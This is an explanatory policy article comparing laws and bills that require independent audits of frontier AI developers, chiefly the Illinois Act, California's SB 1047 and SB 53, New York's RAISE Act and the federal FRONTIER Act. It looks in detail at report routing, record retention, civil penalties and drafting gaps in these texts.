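# Reporting, record-keeping and penalties in laws that require audits of frontier AI developers

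## What an audit mandate contains and where one exists

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains AI models near the limit of what current computing power allows. The US state laws on frontier AI set the threshold at models that take more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train. These laws address catastrophic risk, which they define as the risk that a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits what would be a serious crime with no human overseeing it, or escapes the control of its developer or user. The heaviest duties fall on large frontier developers, which are those that, together with their affiliates, had over $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

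The central duty in these laws is to write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework, which is the developer's own set of rules for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. The framework covers matters such as which capabilities would count as dangerous, what the company does when it finds one, and how it protects its models from theft. Because the developer both writes the framework and reports on its own compliance, outsiders have to trust much of what it reports.

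An audit mandate legally requires a developer to have an independent outside party check and report on its compliance. The law firm Cooley describes this as a change from requiring companies to document how they manage risk to requiring them to show that their processes work as intended.

### What the auditor checks

The auditor checks the company's conduct against a written standard. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the only US law so far that requires annual audits of frontier developers, that standard is the statute's section on frameworks and transparency. The section also requires the developer to comply with its own framework, so the auditor has to check compliance with both the law and the company's promises. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill now before Congress, has a narrower audit clause that covers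 only compliance with the framework.

This is different work from testing a model. Suppose a framework promises that before every release the safety team will measure how much the model helps a novice to make a pathogen, and that a named executive will hold the release if the score passes a threshold. A tester runs the measurement, and the result is a finding about the model. An auditor asks for the test logs, the release date and the executive's sign-off, and the result is a finding about the company. The test may have finished a week after launch. Someone may have moved the threshold once the score came in, or the executive may never have had the authority to stop anything. (Both the Illinois Act and the federal bill require the auditor to assess internal controls in detail, including whether the senior people in charge have real power.)

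Auditing and outside testing overlap. Illinois requires a framework to describe how the developer uses third parties to assess catastrophic risk, so the auditor's checks include the outside tester's work. Cooley also expects AI auditors to face harder judgements than finance or privacy auditors do, because they will have to judge whether a safety measure is effective. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) uses "third-party assessment" to cover evaluating, auditing and verifying, so a reader who sees that phrase in a bill or a press release needs to check which of them the text requires.

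A developer can pass a compliance audit by promising little. If its framework commits it only to "consider appropriate testing", almost any conduct complies. To address this, the federal bill would have a new official in the Commerce Department set minimum requirements for frameworks. The very largest developers would also need a separate assessment, at least every six months, of whether their framework and safety measures are adequate. Adequacy matters more than compliance but is much harder to judge. The Center for Democracy and Technology says it is notoriously difficult to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure, and finds little agreement on what the key risks are. Legislators have probably started with compliance because it gives auditors a written standard to check against.

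### Who is involved

The developer chooses and pays the auditor, as companies do in financial audits. This creates the same conflict of interest, because the auditor depends for income on the firm it judges. Illinois bars either side from having a financial interest in the other and bars payment that depends on the audit's result, which removes the crudest forms of the conflict.

The *auditor* is an outside organisation with expertise in the safety of frontier models. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, by the advocacy group Transparency Coalition, compares such auditors to the big accounting firms, which stake their reputation on each signature. Its example is Arthur Andersen, which collapsed as a result of approving the accounts of the energy company Enron. The comparison is fair, but reputation disciplines an auditor only when outsiders can later compare the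 audit with what happened, and for that they need access to the report.

The *attorney general* is a state's chief legal officer, who can take the developer to court. A *supervising agency* administers the law and receives reports. In Illinois, this is the Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, which collects incident reports and risk summaries but cannot itself fine a developer for a missing audit.

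The *public*, which includes journalists, researchers, customers and investors, receives the least information. The developer may have to publish a redacted report, from which it has removed trade secrets and security details, a summary of the findings, or both. Illinois requires both, but gives private citizens no right to sue over a violation.

### Why a duty to "have an audit" is not enough

Suppose a law required only that every large frontier developer hire an independent auditor each year. A developer could hire a competent firm, which finds and reports that the company skipped half of its promised tests. The company's lawyers could then read the report, show it to nobody and delete it a year later. The developer would have complied with the law without anyone outside the company and its auditor learning about the skipped tests.

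Developers have reasons to behave like this. Cooley warns its clients that audit reports may become "roadmaps for regulators" and may turn up as evidence in investigations and lawsuits, and it advises them to review the role of legal privilege in the audit process. That is ordinary legal advice, and a drafter should assume that every developer will receive it. How much an audit mandate achieves therefore depends heavily on the provisions around the audit:

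- **The route of the report.** Someone has to receive it, in some version and by some date. An attorney general who gets the unredacted report can act on the auditor's findings directly. One who gets only the redacted report sees what the developer has chosen to leave in, and may have to fight for the rest.
- **The retention period.** This is how long the developer must keep the report, and whether anyone must keep the auditor's working papers, the notes and evidence behind it. A harm may come to light years after the audit that should have caught the cause. By then the papers may be the only way to tell whether the auditor missed the problem or the developer hid it.
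- **The sanctions.** These are the consequences for a developer that skips the audit, obstructs the auditor or makes a materially false statement to the auditor. The usual one is a civil penalty, a fine that a public authority recovers without a criminal conviction. A law can also provide for court orders, a bar on deployment or an outside monitor.

The parts of an audit mandate depend on each other. A fine for misleading the auditor is hard to collect if the working papers are gone, and a long retention period for the developer's records does little good if no official has the right to request them.

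### Duty, sanction and enforcement

A statute that says a developer "shall" do something creates a duty, but breaching that duty has a legal consequence only if an enforcement provision attaches one. Even then, an official must have the power to impose the consequence, find out about the breach and decide that the case is worth bringing. A strictly worded law can fail at any of these points.

Illinois law requires a large frontier developer to have an annual audit and to give the auditor access to all materials reasonably necessary for the work. A developer that does not have the audit faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation, which the attorney general can sue to recover. The penalty clause lists specific breaches, however, and refusing access is not one of them. A prosecutor could argue that an audit without access does not count as an audit. That argument might succeed,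 but a penalty for refusing access would depend on it. The U.S. House of Representatives bill has a broader clause, under which any violation of the section that contains the audit duty carries a fine, and each day of a continuing violation counts separately.

An attorney general with full legal authority may still not sue, either because the office lacks staff who can read a model evaluation or because it has many consumer fraud cases that look easier to win. Some breaches are also hard to detect. Anyone can notice that a required audit report hasn't been published, but an auditor misled by the developer may sign a clean report in good faith. In Illinois, only the attorney general can sue for these penalties, so no one else can seek them if that office declines. The federal bill would let the US attorney general sue, along with any state attorney general who had opted in to receive reports.

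### Where things stand in December 2026

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois Act in early July 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, count Illinois as the third state, after California and New York, to impose transparency and safety duties on large AI developers, and the first to require annual independent audits. Published summaries differ on when the Act begins because it starts in stages. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the framework duties begin on January 1, 2028, and the audit duty begins on that date or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. No developer has yet had to undergo an audit under the Act, so for now it can be judged only on its text.

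| Jurisdiction | Audit duty for frontier developers | Start date | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Yes, annual | January 1, 2028 | State attorney general |
| California | None | – | State attorney general, for the law's other duties |
| New York | None | – | State attorney general, for the law's other duties |
| United States (federal) | Proposed, annual | One year after enactment | US attorney general and opted-in state attorneys general |
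| European Union | None; relies on regulator powers and external evaluation | – | European Commission |

California's and New York's frontier AI laws follow the same template, requiring frameworks, transparency reports and incident reports but no audits. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) finds that the Illinois audit duty has "no analog" in either law. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which included an audit clause, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) supports starting with disclosure, arguing that mandated transparency suits a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report that Ziosi co-wrote with lead writer Scott Singer, also treats California's law as a first step and concludes that the state will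 need a stronger system for evaluating and assessing AI.

Two newer California laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, regulate AI auditors but don't require frontier developers to hire one. Newsom signed both on September 9, 2026, and StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) refers to them as "new audit requirements". SB 813 has a state agency designate organisations qualified to assess AI systems. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, a press release from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, calls the framework voluntary. AB 1405 requires a public registry of AI auditors by January 1, 2029 and bars unregistered persons from carrying out covered audits from then on, as Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports. The two laws may still matter a good deal for any later mandate, which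 would need qualified auditors.

Virginia's legislature has asked a commission to study how the state might license AI auditors, according to the Transparency Coalition. The coalition's late October survey of state action listed Illinois as the only state with an audit requirement for frontier developers.

The European Union's AI Act does not require developers of general-purpose models to undergo annual compliance audits. The European Commission can demand information and evaluate a model itself or through outside experts, and the riskiest models are also subject to external evaluation. Cooley notes that another EU law, the Digital Services Act, does require independent audits of very large online platforms and search engines.

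U.S. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23, 2026 with four co-sponsors. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the bill was referred to two House committees the same day. In September, CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported that OpenAI supported parts of the bill, the first time the company had backed a federal audit mandate. Progress in the House has been slow. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that none of those eleven bills had reached the floor by mid-September.

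The bill could also undo the one mandate that exists. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office says the bill would prohibit states from imposing new substantive obligations on third-party auditing of frontier developers, and it lists the Illinois Act among the clause's targets. It is debatable how far a ban on "new" obligations would apply to an existing statute. If the bill has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

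## The audit clause in California's vetoed SB 1047 and the bills that followed

California's legislature passed an audit mandate two years before Illinois did. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill, SB 1047, in February 2024. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million worth of computing power to train, whatever the developer's revenue. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, but its text is still useful to drafters. It set demanding audit requirements, though its penalty clause did little to enforce them.

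### What the auditor had to check

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), as passed by both houses, contains the audit duty in section 22603(e). From January 1, 2026, developers would have had to hire a third-party auditor every year to check their compliance with all of section 22603. That section covered cybersecurity, the ability to shut a model down, testing before release, incident reports and the "safety and security protocol", the bill's name for what later laws call a frontier AI framework. It also would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", meaning mass casualties, at least $500 million in damage from certain causes, or comparably grave harm.

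This scope would have made it hard for a developer to pass the audit by promising little. The protocol had to state its requirements objectively and in enough detail for a third party to tell readily whether the developer had followed them. Its protections, if carried out, also had to satisfy a duty of reasonable care. An auditor could therefore have reported a vague protocol as a violation in itself. The drawback is that the auditor would have had to judge what reasonable care means for a new kind of technology.

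The auditor had a right to unredacted materials, as far as the work required them. The report had to include:

- a detailed assessment of the steps the developer took to comply
- any violations the auditor found, with recommendations for improving compliance
- a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for compliance had real power
- the lead auditor's signature, certifying the results

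The bill left the rules for auditors to California's Government Operations Agency. The agency would have had to issue binding regulations to ensure the integrity, independence and effectiveness of audits, and a new nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have had to approve them. The first regulations were due by January 1, 2027, a year after the audit duty was to begin. Until then, auditors would have had only "best practices for auditors" to follow. The audit clause called for a "third-party" and "independent" auditor but contained no other conflict-of-interest rules, so a developer's first auditor might have had financial ties to the developer that the regulations would later forbid.

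### Where the report went

SB 1047 would have required the developer to keep the unredacted audit report for as long as the model remained available for commercial or public use, plus five years. A developer that released a model in March 2026 and withdrew it in March 2029 would have had to keep every audit report on that model until March 2034. For a model that anyone can download and copy, the period might never have ended. The same period would have applied to the protocol and to the developer's test records, which had to be detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. The audit clause did not require the auditor to keep working papers.

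The developer also had to publish a redacted copy of the report and send that copy to the attorney general. It could redact only what was reasonably necessary to protect public safety, trade secrets or information that state or federal law makes confidential. The attorney general could get the unredacted report on request. Reports disclosed to the attorney general were exempt from the California Public Records Act, so a journalist or a competitor could not have used that law to obtain the full version from the state.

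On paper, this gave the public more than most later texts do, because outsiders would have seen the report itself, not just a summary. But the audit clause set no deadline for publishing the report or sending it to the attorney general, although the bill gave developers 30 days to publish a materially changed protocol. The clause also did not require developers to explain their redactions, so the attorney general would have seen only the developer's redacted version when deciding whether to request the full report.

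Section 22603(f) required a second document, a yearly statement of compliance that would have gone to the attorney general without any request. The chief technology officer or someone more senior had to sign it. The first statement was due within 30 days of a model's release, and the duty continued for as long as the model stayed in use. The statement had to cover the critical harms the model might cause and the risk that the protocol would fail to prevent them even if the developer followed it. The officer also had to describe how they had verified compliance, which materials they had reviewed and how to contact any third parties they had relied on. These details might have been the most useful part for an investigator, since they would have identified documents to demand and people to interview.

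### What a skipped audit would have cost

Section 22606 would have let the attorney general sue over any violation of the bill, but the large fines would have applied only if the violation caused death, bodily harm, or harm to or theft of property, or constituted an imminent risk or threat to public safety. Those fines could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation and 30% for a later one. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, the maximums would have been $10 million and $30 million.

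A developer whose only violation was failing to hire an auditor would normally have met none of these conditions. The attorney general could still have asked a court to order the audit, declare that the developer had broken the law, award legal costs and grant any other relief the court thought appropriate. The bill also allowed damages, but a missed audit rarely causes a loss that a court can measure in money.

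A company that defies a court order risks being held in contempt. But the attorney general would first have had to notice the missing audit, sue and win, and a developer that then complied would have lost little more than its legal fees. The same was true of a developer that kept documents from the auditor or blacked out too much of the published report. The attorney general could have argued that skipping the audit was itself an imminent threat to public safety. That argument would probably have required separate evidence that the model was dangerous, which is the kind of evidence an audit is supposed to help produce.

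The developer risked even less by misleading the auditor. The audit clause banned misrepresentation only by the auditor. Another section barred developers from making false or materially misleading statements about their protocols, but only if the statement already broke another state law.

Auditors, by contrast, could have been fined even if no harm had occurred. The maximum fines appear to have been $50,000 for a first violation, $100,000 for each later one and $10 million in total for related violations. An auditor that recklessly broke the agency's rules could therefore have been fined, even though a developer that refused to hire an auditor would have owed nothing if no harm resulted.

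### Three faulty references

The auditor penalties also contain what looks like a drafting error. Section 22606 penalises an auditor for any violation of paragraph (6) of the audit clause, and for violating the other paragraphs intentionally or with reckless disregard. But paragraph (6) requires the developer to publish the redacted report and give the attorney general access, so an auditor cannot violate it. The drafters almost certainly meant paragraph (7), which bans auditors from knowingly making a material misrepresentation. That paragraph already contains the word "knowingly", which would explain why the penalty clause adds no separate test of intent for it.

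This error might not have mattered much, since an auditor who knowingly misrepresents a finding also acts intentionally and would have fallen under the second half of the clause. Another error could have caused more trouble, because the $50,000 ceiling applies to "a first violation of Section 22604", the section on companies that rent out computing clusters. An auditor facing a first fine could have argued that the bill set no amount for it. The audit clause also cites subdivision (d) of another section for the auditing regulations, but those are in (e), and (d) covers computing thresholds.

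These errors may be left over from renumbering. The California Legislature lists ten rounds of amendments to the bill between March 20 and August 22, 2024. A court might well have disregarded all three errors, but each would have given a defence lawyer an argument.

### How the fines came to depend on harm

Earlier versions of SB 1047 had tougher penalties. The California Legislature's print of April 16, 2024 required developers to conduct audits but did not yet require outside auditors, calling for third parties only "as appropriate". The main check was a yearly certification of compliance, which a senior officer had to sign under penalty of perjury. An officer who knowingly signed a false certification could have faced criminal charges.

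The certification would have gone to the Frontier Model Division, a proposed regulator inside the state's Department of Technology. The division would have reviewed the certifications, published summaries of its findings and advised the attorney general on possible violations. Civil penalties could have reached 10% of the cost of developing the model, excluding labour, and 30% for a repeat violation. The attorney general would have had to show harm or an imminent threat to get an injunction, but not to seek these penalties. The final text reversed this, allowing injunctions for any violation and the large fines only after harm or an imminent threat.

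*SB 1047* (2024), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing on June 18, sets out amendments that would have made audits compulsory. From January 1, 2028, developers would have needed a certificate of compliance from an auditor accredited by the Frontier Model Division before using or releasing a covered model. The committee opened its case for the bill with a letter from current and former employees of AI companies, who warned that these companies have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight. The committee described the bill's requirements as "not onerous" because developers already claimed to do much of what it required. Three business groups, the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Chamber of Progress, opposed the bill.

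This was the strongest form the audit requirement took in California. A developer that released a model without a certificate would have risked a fine of up to 10% of its non-labour development costs, even if no one proved harm. A certificate that a developer must get from a state-accredited auditor before release comes fairly close to a licence, although the committee denied that the bill created a state-sponsored licensing regime.

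The penalties shrank in August, and the best-documented request for the change came from the AI developer Anthropic. Anthropic (2024) wrote to the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee on July 23, offering to support the bill if the legislature amended it. A forum comment, *What's the evidence that this document is real / written by Anthropic?*, quotes the central request to focus on "deterrence rather than pre-harm enforcement". Anthropic argued that AI catastrophes were still hypothetical and that companies were still working out how best to prevent them. It wanted the state to hold companies responsible for catastrophes they caused rather than decide in advance what precautions they should take. Other critics objected that the threat of criminal penalties would put people off building AI at all.

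Wiener accepted much of this. Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) reported that the amendments removed the criminal penalties for perjury and abolished the Frontier Model Division. Wiener said the changes addressed core concerns of industry leaders and took the open-source community into account. The *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* explains that civil penalties would apply only to violations that cause harm or an imminent threat, to address concerns about premature enforcement.

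Some descriptions of the amended bill are slightly inaccurate. MultiState's *California Committee Advances Major AI Legislation But with Changes* describes the amendments as limiting civil actions to harmful violations and a few other cases, but the final text would have let the attorney general sue over any violation, with the large fines depending on harm. Campus Technology wrote that false statements to the authorities would now carry only civil penalties, but even a civil penalty for a false compliance statement would generally have required harm or an imminent threat.

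In a second letter, in August, Anthropic (2024) wrote that the bill still had some concerning aspects of pre-harm enforcement "in auditing and GovOps", meaning the Government Operations Agency. Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024) attributes this concern to the agency's power to set binding requirements for private auditors. On August 19, the U.S. House Science Committee Democrats (2024) told the speaker of the California Assembly that the amendments had improved the bill but that substantial problems remained in its underlying design.

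There is a reasonable case for Anthropic's position. Fining companies for departing from today's safety practices may lock in practices that turn out to be poor. The final bill also gave developers a reason to write good protocols without such fines, because a court deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care would have considered the protocol's quality and how closely the developer had followed it. In its August letter, Anthropic said this would create real incentives to take foreseeable risks seriously.

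The argument is weaker for audits. An audit is meant to find failures before they hurt anyone, and a fine that depends on harm gives a developer little reason to hire an auditor. Requiring an audit also does not commit the state to any particular safety practice. The legislature could have kept a modest fine for missing an audit or failing to publish a report, while removing all other fines that apply before harm occurs.

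### The veto

The Assembly passed the bill on August 28, 2024, and the Senate on August 29. Newsom vetoed it on September 29 (Foley & Lardner, 2024). In his veto message, quoted in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), he objected mainly to which models the bill covered. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill did not take into account whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, and that it applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model.

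None of this was an argument against audits. Newsom agreed that the state should not wait for a catastrophe, and wrote that consequences for bad actors "must be clear and enforceable". The August amendments had made the bill worse by that standard, although he did not say so. Senator Scott Wiener called the veto "a setback for everyone who believes in oversight of massive corporations" in *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, published by his office.

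### SB 53 gains an audit clause and loses it

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of academics and policy experts, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, which published its final report in June 2025. The group endorsed transparency but argued that it is limited because developers can disclose only what they know. It called third-party risk assessment essential for building evidence about a model's risks.

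Wiener based his next bill, SB 53, on the report. The July 8, 2025 version required safety protocols, transparency reports and incident reports, but not audits. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection compared self-assessment to letting students grade their own exams, and it added an audit requirement on July 16 with Wiener's agreement.

The new clause was milder than the one in SB 1047. From January 1, 2030, a large developer, defined in this draft as one with a model above 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in annual revenue, would have had to hire an independent auditor at least once a year. The auditor would have reported on whether the developer had substantially complied with its own protocol, and on any part of the protocol too unclear for the auditor to tell. The second task is a good way to handle the vague framework, because the auditor would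 have had to point out promises that nobody can check without the law having to define an adequate protocol. The auditor would also have needed at least one person with expertise in corporate compliance and one with technical expertise in model safety.

Outsiders would have seen much less than under SB 1047. The developer had to keep the report for five years, but the clause did not require it to publish the report in any form or to show the full text to the attorney general. Within 30 days of finishing, the auditor had to send the attorney general a high-level summary, which was exempt from public records requests. The public would have received only an annual report from the attorney general that combined the summaries with other information and left out companies' names. This draft was better designed than its predecessor in one respect, because the summary came straight from the auditor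 by a fixed date, and the auditor could not knowingly misstate or omit a material fact.

The draft also brought back fines that did not depend on harm. They came in three levels:

- **Up to $10,000** for an unknowing violation that created no material risk of death, serious injury or catastrophe. The first time, the developer had 30 days to put it right and pay nothing.
- **Up to $100,000** for a knowing violation that created no such risk, or an unknowing one that did.
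- **Up to $1 million** for a knowing violation that created such a risk, and up to $10 million for any later one.

A company that deliberately skipped its audit would probably have faced the middle level of fine. That fine is small for a frontier developer, but SB 1047 would have imposed none in the same case. An auditor that broke the law faced a fine of at most $10,000, a fifth of SB 1047's apparent maximum for a first violation.

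The 2030 start date was a concession to people who doubted that enough auditors existed. Commenters on the working group's draft had described an immature field without agreed standards, in which evaluators struggled to get access to models. The committee thought that a legal duty could help create the market, and that four years would be enough for it to grow. SB 53's sponsors were the advocacy groups Encode Justice, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill, while the California Chamber of Commerce and a coalition of technology trade groups opposed it unless amended.

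Amendments in early September removed the audit clause less than two months after it appeared in the bill. Anthropic endorsed the bill on September 8, saying that it had carefully considered the lessons of SB 1047 (Anthropic, 2025). The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection took up the September 5 version at a hearing on September 11. *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, from the Office of Senator Scott Wiener, presents the bill that the legislature then passed as a set of transparency requirements, with incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047.

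### Which version of New York's RAISE Act had audits

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act also lost an audit clause, but sources disagree about when. According to the July 2025 analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the act had just passed both houses in New York with a clause on independent audits. The analysis calls the audits arguably the most significant difference between the act and SB 53. It also lists fines of up to $10 million for a first violation of the transparency requirements and $30 million for a repeat, as well as $10,000 for each violation of the whistleblower provisions.

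The confusion arises because New York adds a letter to a bill's number each time legislators amend the text. The committee's footnote links to print A of Assembly Bill A6453, but the houses passed print B in June 2025. Print B kept the $10 million and $30 million fines but dropped the audit clause and the whistleblower section. The committee therefore cited New York as a precedent for a requirement that the state's legislators had already removed. A summary that lists annual audits among the passed bill's requirements is probably based on an earlier print.

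Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and the legislature did so in 2026. The amendments rewrote much of the act to follow SB 53, and Hochul said the amended act built on California's framework. They also cut the maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

The table compares what a developer would have risked under each version by skipping an outside audit, assuming nobody was harmed and there was no imminent threat.

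| Version | Outside audit | Maximum fine for skipping it |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, April 2024 | Only "as appropriate" | No separate audit duty |
| SB 1047, June 2024 | Certificate before use or release, from 2028 | 10% of non-labour development cost, then 30% |
| SB 1047, as passed | Annual, from 2026 | None; court orders only |
| SB 53, July 2025 | Annual, from 2030 | $100,000 if deliberate |
| SB 53, as enacted | None | – |
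| RAISE Act, print A | Yes | $10 million, then $30 million |
| RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | None | – |
| RAISE Act, as amended in 2026 | None | – |

### The penalties that became law

SB 53 as enacted allows a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on its severity. The penalty applies to a large frontier developer that fails to publish or send a required document, makes a prohibited false or misleading statement, fails to report a safety incident or fails to follow its own framework. Only California's attorney general can sue for it. New York's attorney general can recover the $1 million and $3 million fines under that state's law, which also bars large developers from operating without registration.

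Neither state makes these fines depend on harm. Wiener had given up penalties without harm in August 2024 and regained them in 2025, though with much lower maximum fines. A California developer that ignores its own framework can now owe up to $1 million even if no harm results. But no outside auditor has to check whether the developer followed its framework, so the attorney general has to learn of a breach from a whistleblower, an incident or the company's own publications.

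## What the Illinois Act requires and what it leaves unpunished

The list of punishable breaches in the Illinois Act, Public Act 104-0538, closely follows California's, but a large frontier developer also faces a fine if it fails to have an audit. Section 10(d) sets detailed rules on who may carry out the audit, what they may see and what they must write. Section 25, which sets the fines, deals with nearly all of those rules in one phrase, so whether breaking a given rule carries a penalty often depends on how a court would read that phrase.

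### What section 10(d) requires

The yearly audit covers compliance with section 10, which requires a framework, a transparency report with each new frontier model, and regular reports to the state summarizing the risks from models the company uses internally. The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" and have experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety.

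The auditor "shall be granted access to all materials reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the Act. This sentence does not specify who must grant access. The drafters must have meant the developer, but the wording puts no clear duty on others, such as an outside testing firm that holds logs the auditor needs.

The developer may impose security protocols on the auditor to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, national security or public safety. It may make the auditor read documents on its premises, and it may restrict note-taking and the copying, keeping or removal of materials. Some of these restrictions are reasonable, since a log of tests on whether a model can help someone make a pathogen could itself be dangerous. But the Act does not require the protocols to be proportionate. An auditor who could take no notes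 would have to write up hundreds of documents from memory, and would have little evidence to support the findings if someone later questioned them. The Act also doesn't require the auditor to keep working papers, and a developer could use the protocols to ensure that few exist.

The audit report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied" with section 10. It must describe and explain any material deviations, recommend improvements and assess the developer's internal controls in detail. It must also list the people involved in the audit, disclose their conflicts of interest, and describe the audit method and the kind of information the auditor reviewed. That last item may be one of the more useful ones, because readers can learn from it whether the auditor read test logs or only interviewed managers. The lead auditor signs the report to certify the results.

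The developer must keep an unredacted copy of the audit report "for as long as a frontier model is deployed plus 5 years". California's SB 1047 tied the same period to a particular model. The Illinois audit covers a company, so it is unclear which model the phrase refers to. It could mean the models on the market in the year of the audit, or any frontier model the company deploys. On the second reading, the developer would have to keep every report until five years after it stopped deploying frontier models altogether. The Act defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so a model used only internally would not extend the period on either reading.

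Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy on its website, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. Section 10(g) allows redactions necessary to protect trade secrets, the developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other law. The developer must describe and justify its redactions as far as it can without revealing the protected information, and keep the removed information for five years.

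### What section 25 punishes

A large frontier developer is liable for a civil penalty if it:

- fails to publish or transmit a "compliant document" that the Act requires it to publish or transmit
- makes a false or misleading statement that section 10(f) bans
- fails to have a third party perform an independent audit "as required by subsection (d)"
- fails to report a critical safety incident
- fails to comply with its own framework

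The penalty depends on how severe the violation is, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

Failing to keep the audit report is not on the list and would be hard to fit under any item that is. By the time a developer deletes a report, the auditor has performed the audit and the developer has published its redacted copy, so the developer has done everything the list covers. A company with a damaging report could therefore delete the full version without owing a fine under section 25. Other laws might still require the company to keep it, for example if the company expected a lawsuit in which the report would be evidence, and section 30 of the Act leaves such duties in place.

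The word "compliant" in the first item probably helps the state. A developer that blacks out far more than section 10(g) allows has arguably not published a compliant document. The attorney general could make the same argument against a developer that left out the required explanation of its redactions. The item helps the state less if a developer ignores its request for the report. Section 10(d) requires the developer to "grant" the agency and the attorney general access to the report on request, and a defence lawyer would point out that granting access is neither publishing nor transmitting.

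The Act sets no penalty for auditors, so an auditor who knowingly signs a false report can't be fined under it. Unlike SB 1047 and the July 2025 draft of SB 53, it also doesn't ban auditors from knowingly misrepresenting material facts.

### A blocked auditor

Suppose an auditor asks for the emails in which executives decided to release a model. The developer refuses, saying the auditor doesn't reasonably need them, and the auditor finishes and signs the audit without them.

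The attorney general could argue that the developer never had the audit that the Act requires, because "as required by subsection (d)" brings in every condition in that subsection, including access to all reasonably necessary materials. The argument looks strong for some of the other conditions. If the auditor owned shares in the developer, or if the fee depended on a clean result, the developer broke a rule about whom it could hire and on what terms, and one could naturally conclude that it did not have the independent audit that subsection (d) requires.

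The developer would reply that the phrase only identifies which audit the legislature meant. A third party did perform an audit, and the legislature could have listed refusal of access if it had wanted to punish that. Courts also tend to read ambiguous penalty clauses narrowly. The attorney general would probably win against a developer that shut the auditor out almost completely, since hardly anyone would call the result an audit of compliance. But a developer that withheld only some documents would have a good chance of avoiding a fine, because "reasonably necessary" is a matter of judgement and the developer could present many of its refusals as security protocols.

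There are two other ways to put pressure on such a developer. First, the auditor must report material deviations from section 10, which includes the access rule, so a serious refusal of access belongs in the report. The developer would then have to publish that finding unless it could show that redacting it was necessary to protect a trade secret or another listed interest. This works only if the auditor is willing to embarrass the client that pays it. Second, if a developer promises in its framework to give its auditor full access and then breaks that promise, it has failed to comply with its own framework, a failure that section 25 explicitly punishes. No rule requires a developer to include that promise, but customers or investors could press for it.

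### A misled auditor

The Act covers false statements better. Section 10(f) bans frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their frontier models or about how they manage that risk. It also bans large frontier developers from making such statements about how they implement or comply with their frameworks. Neither ban is limited to public statements. If a large frontier developer falsely tells its auditor that it ran a test promised in its framework, it has made a false statement about compliance, and section 25 sets a fine for that.

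The bans cover only these subjects. A false statement about the developer's financial ties to the auditor would probably fall outside them. So might a false assurance that the auditor has received every document it asked for, although the attorney general could call it misleading if the missing documents showed a breach of the framework. Staying silent carries even less legal risk. A developer that omits a bad test result from the folder it gives the auditor has made no statement, unless a court treats the folder as an implied claim to be complete.

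Section 10(f) also has an exception for a statement that "was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". The statement must meet both conditions. Suppose a compliance manager relies on a company database that shows the wrong date and tells the auditor that a test finished before the model's release. If the database is usually accurate, the exception should protect the company. If engineers had warned the manager a month earlier that the dates were unreliable, the manager may still have believed the statement, but relying on the database was no longer reasonable. The Act doesn't specify who has to prove good faith, which could decide a case where the only evidence is an employee's memory.

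### What the state receives

The agency and the attorney general automatically get the redacted report. They can also request access to the report, but section 10(d)(4)(B) makes that copy "subject to the redactions permitted under subsection (g)". The requested copy may therefore have the same redactions as the one published on the website. It may show more if the developer made redactions in the published copy that were "appropriate" in some loose sense but do not meet the stricter test in subsection (g). Otherwise, the attorney general has to decide whether a redaction was necessary without seeing the redacted text.

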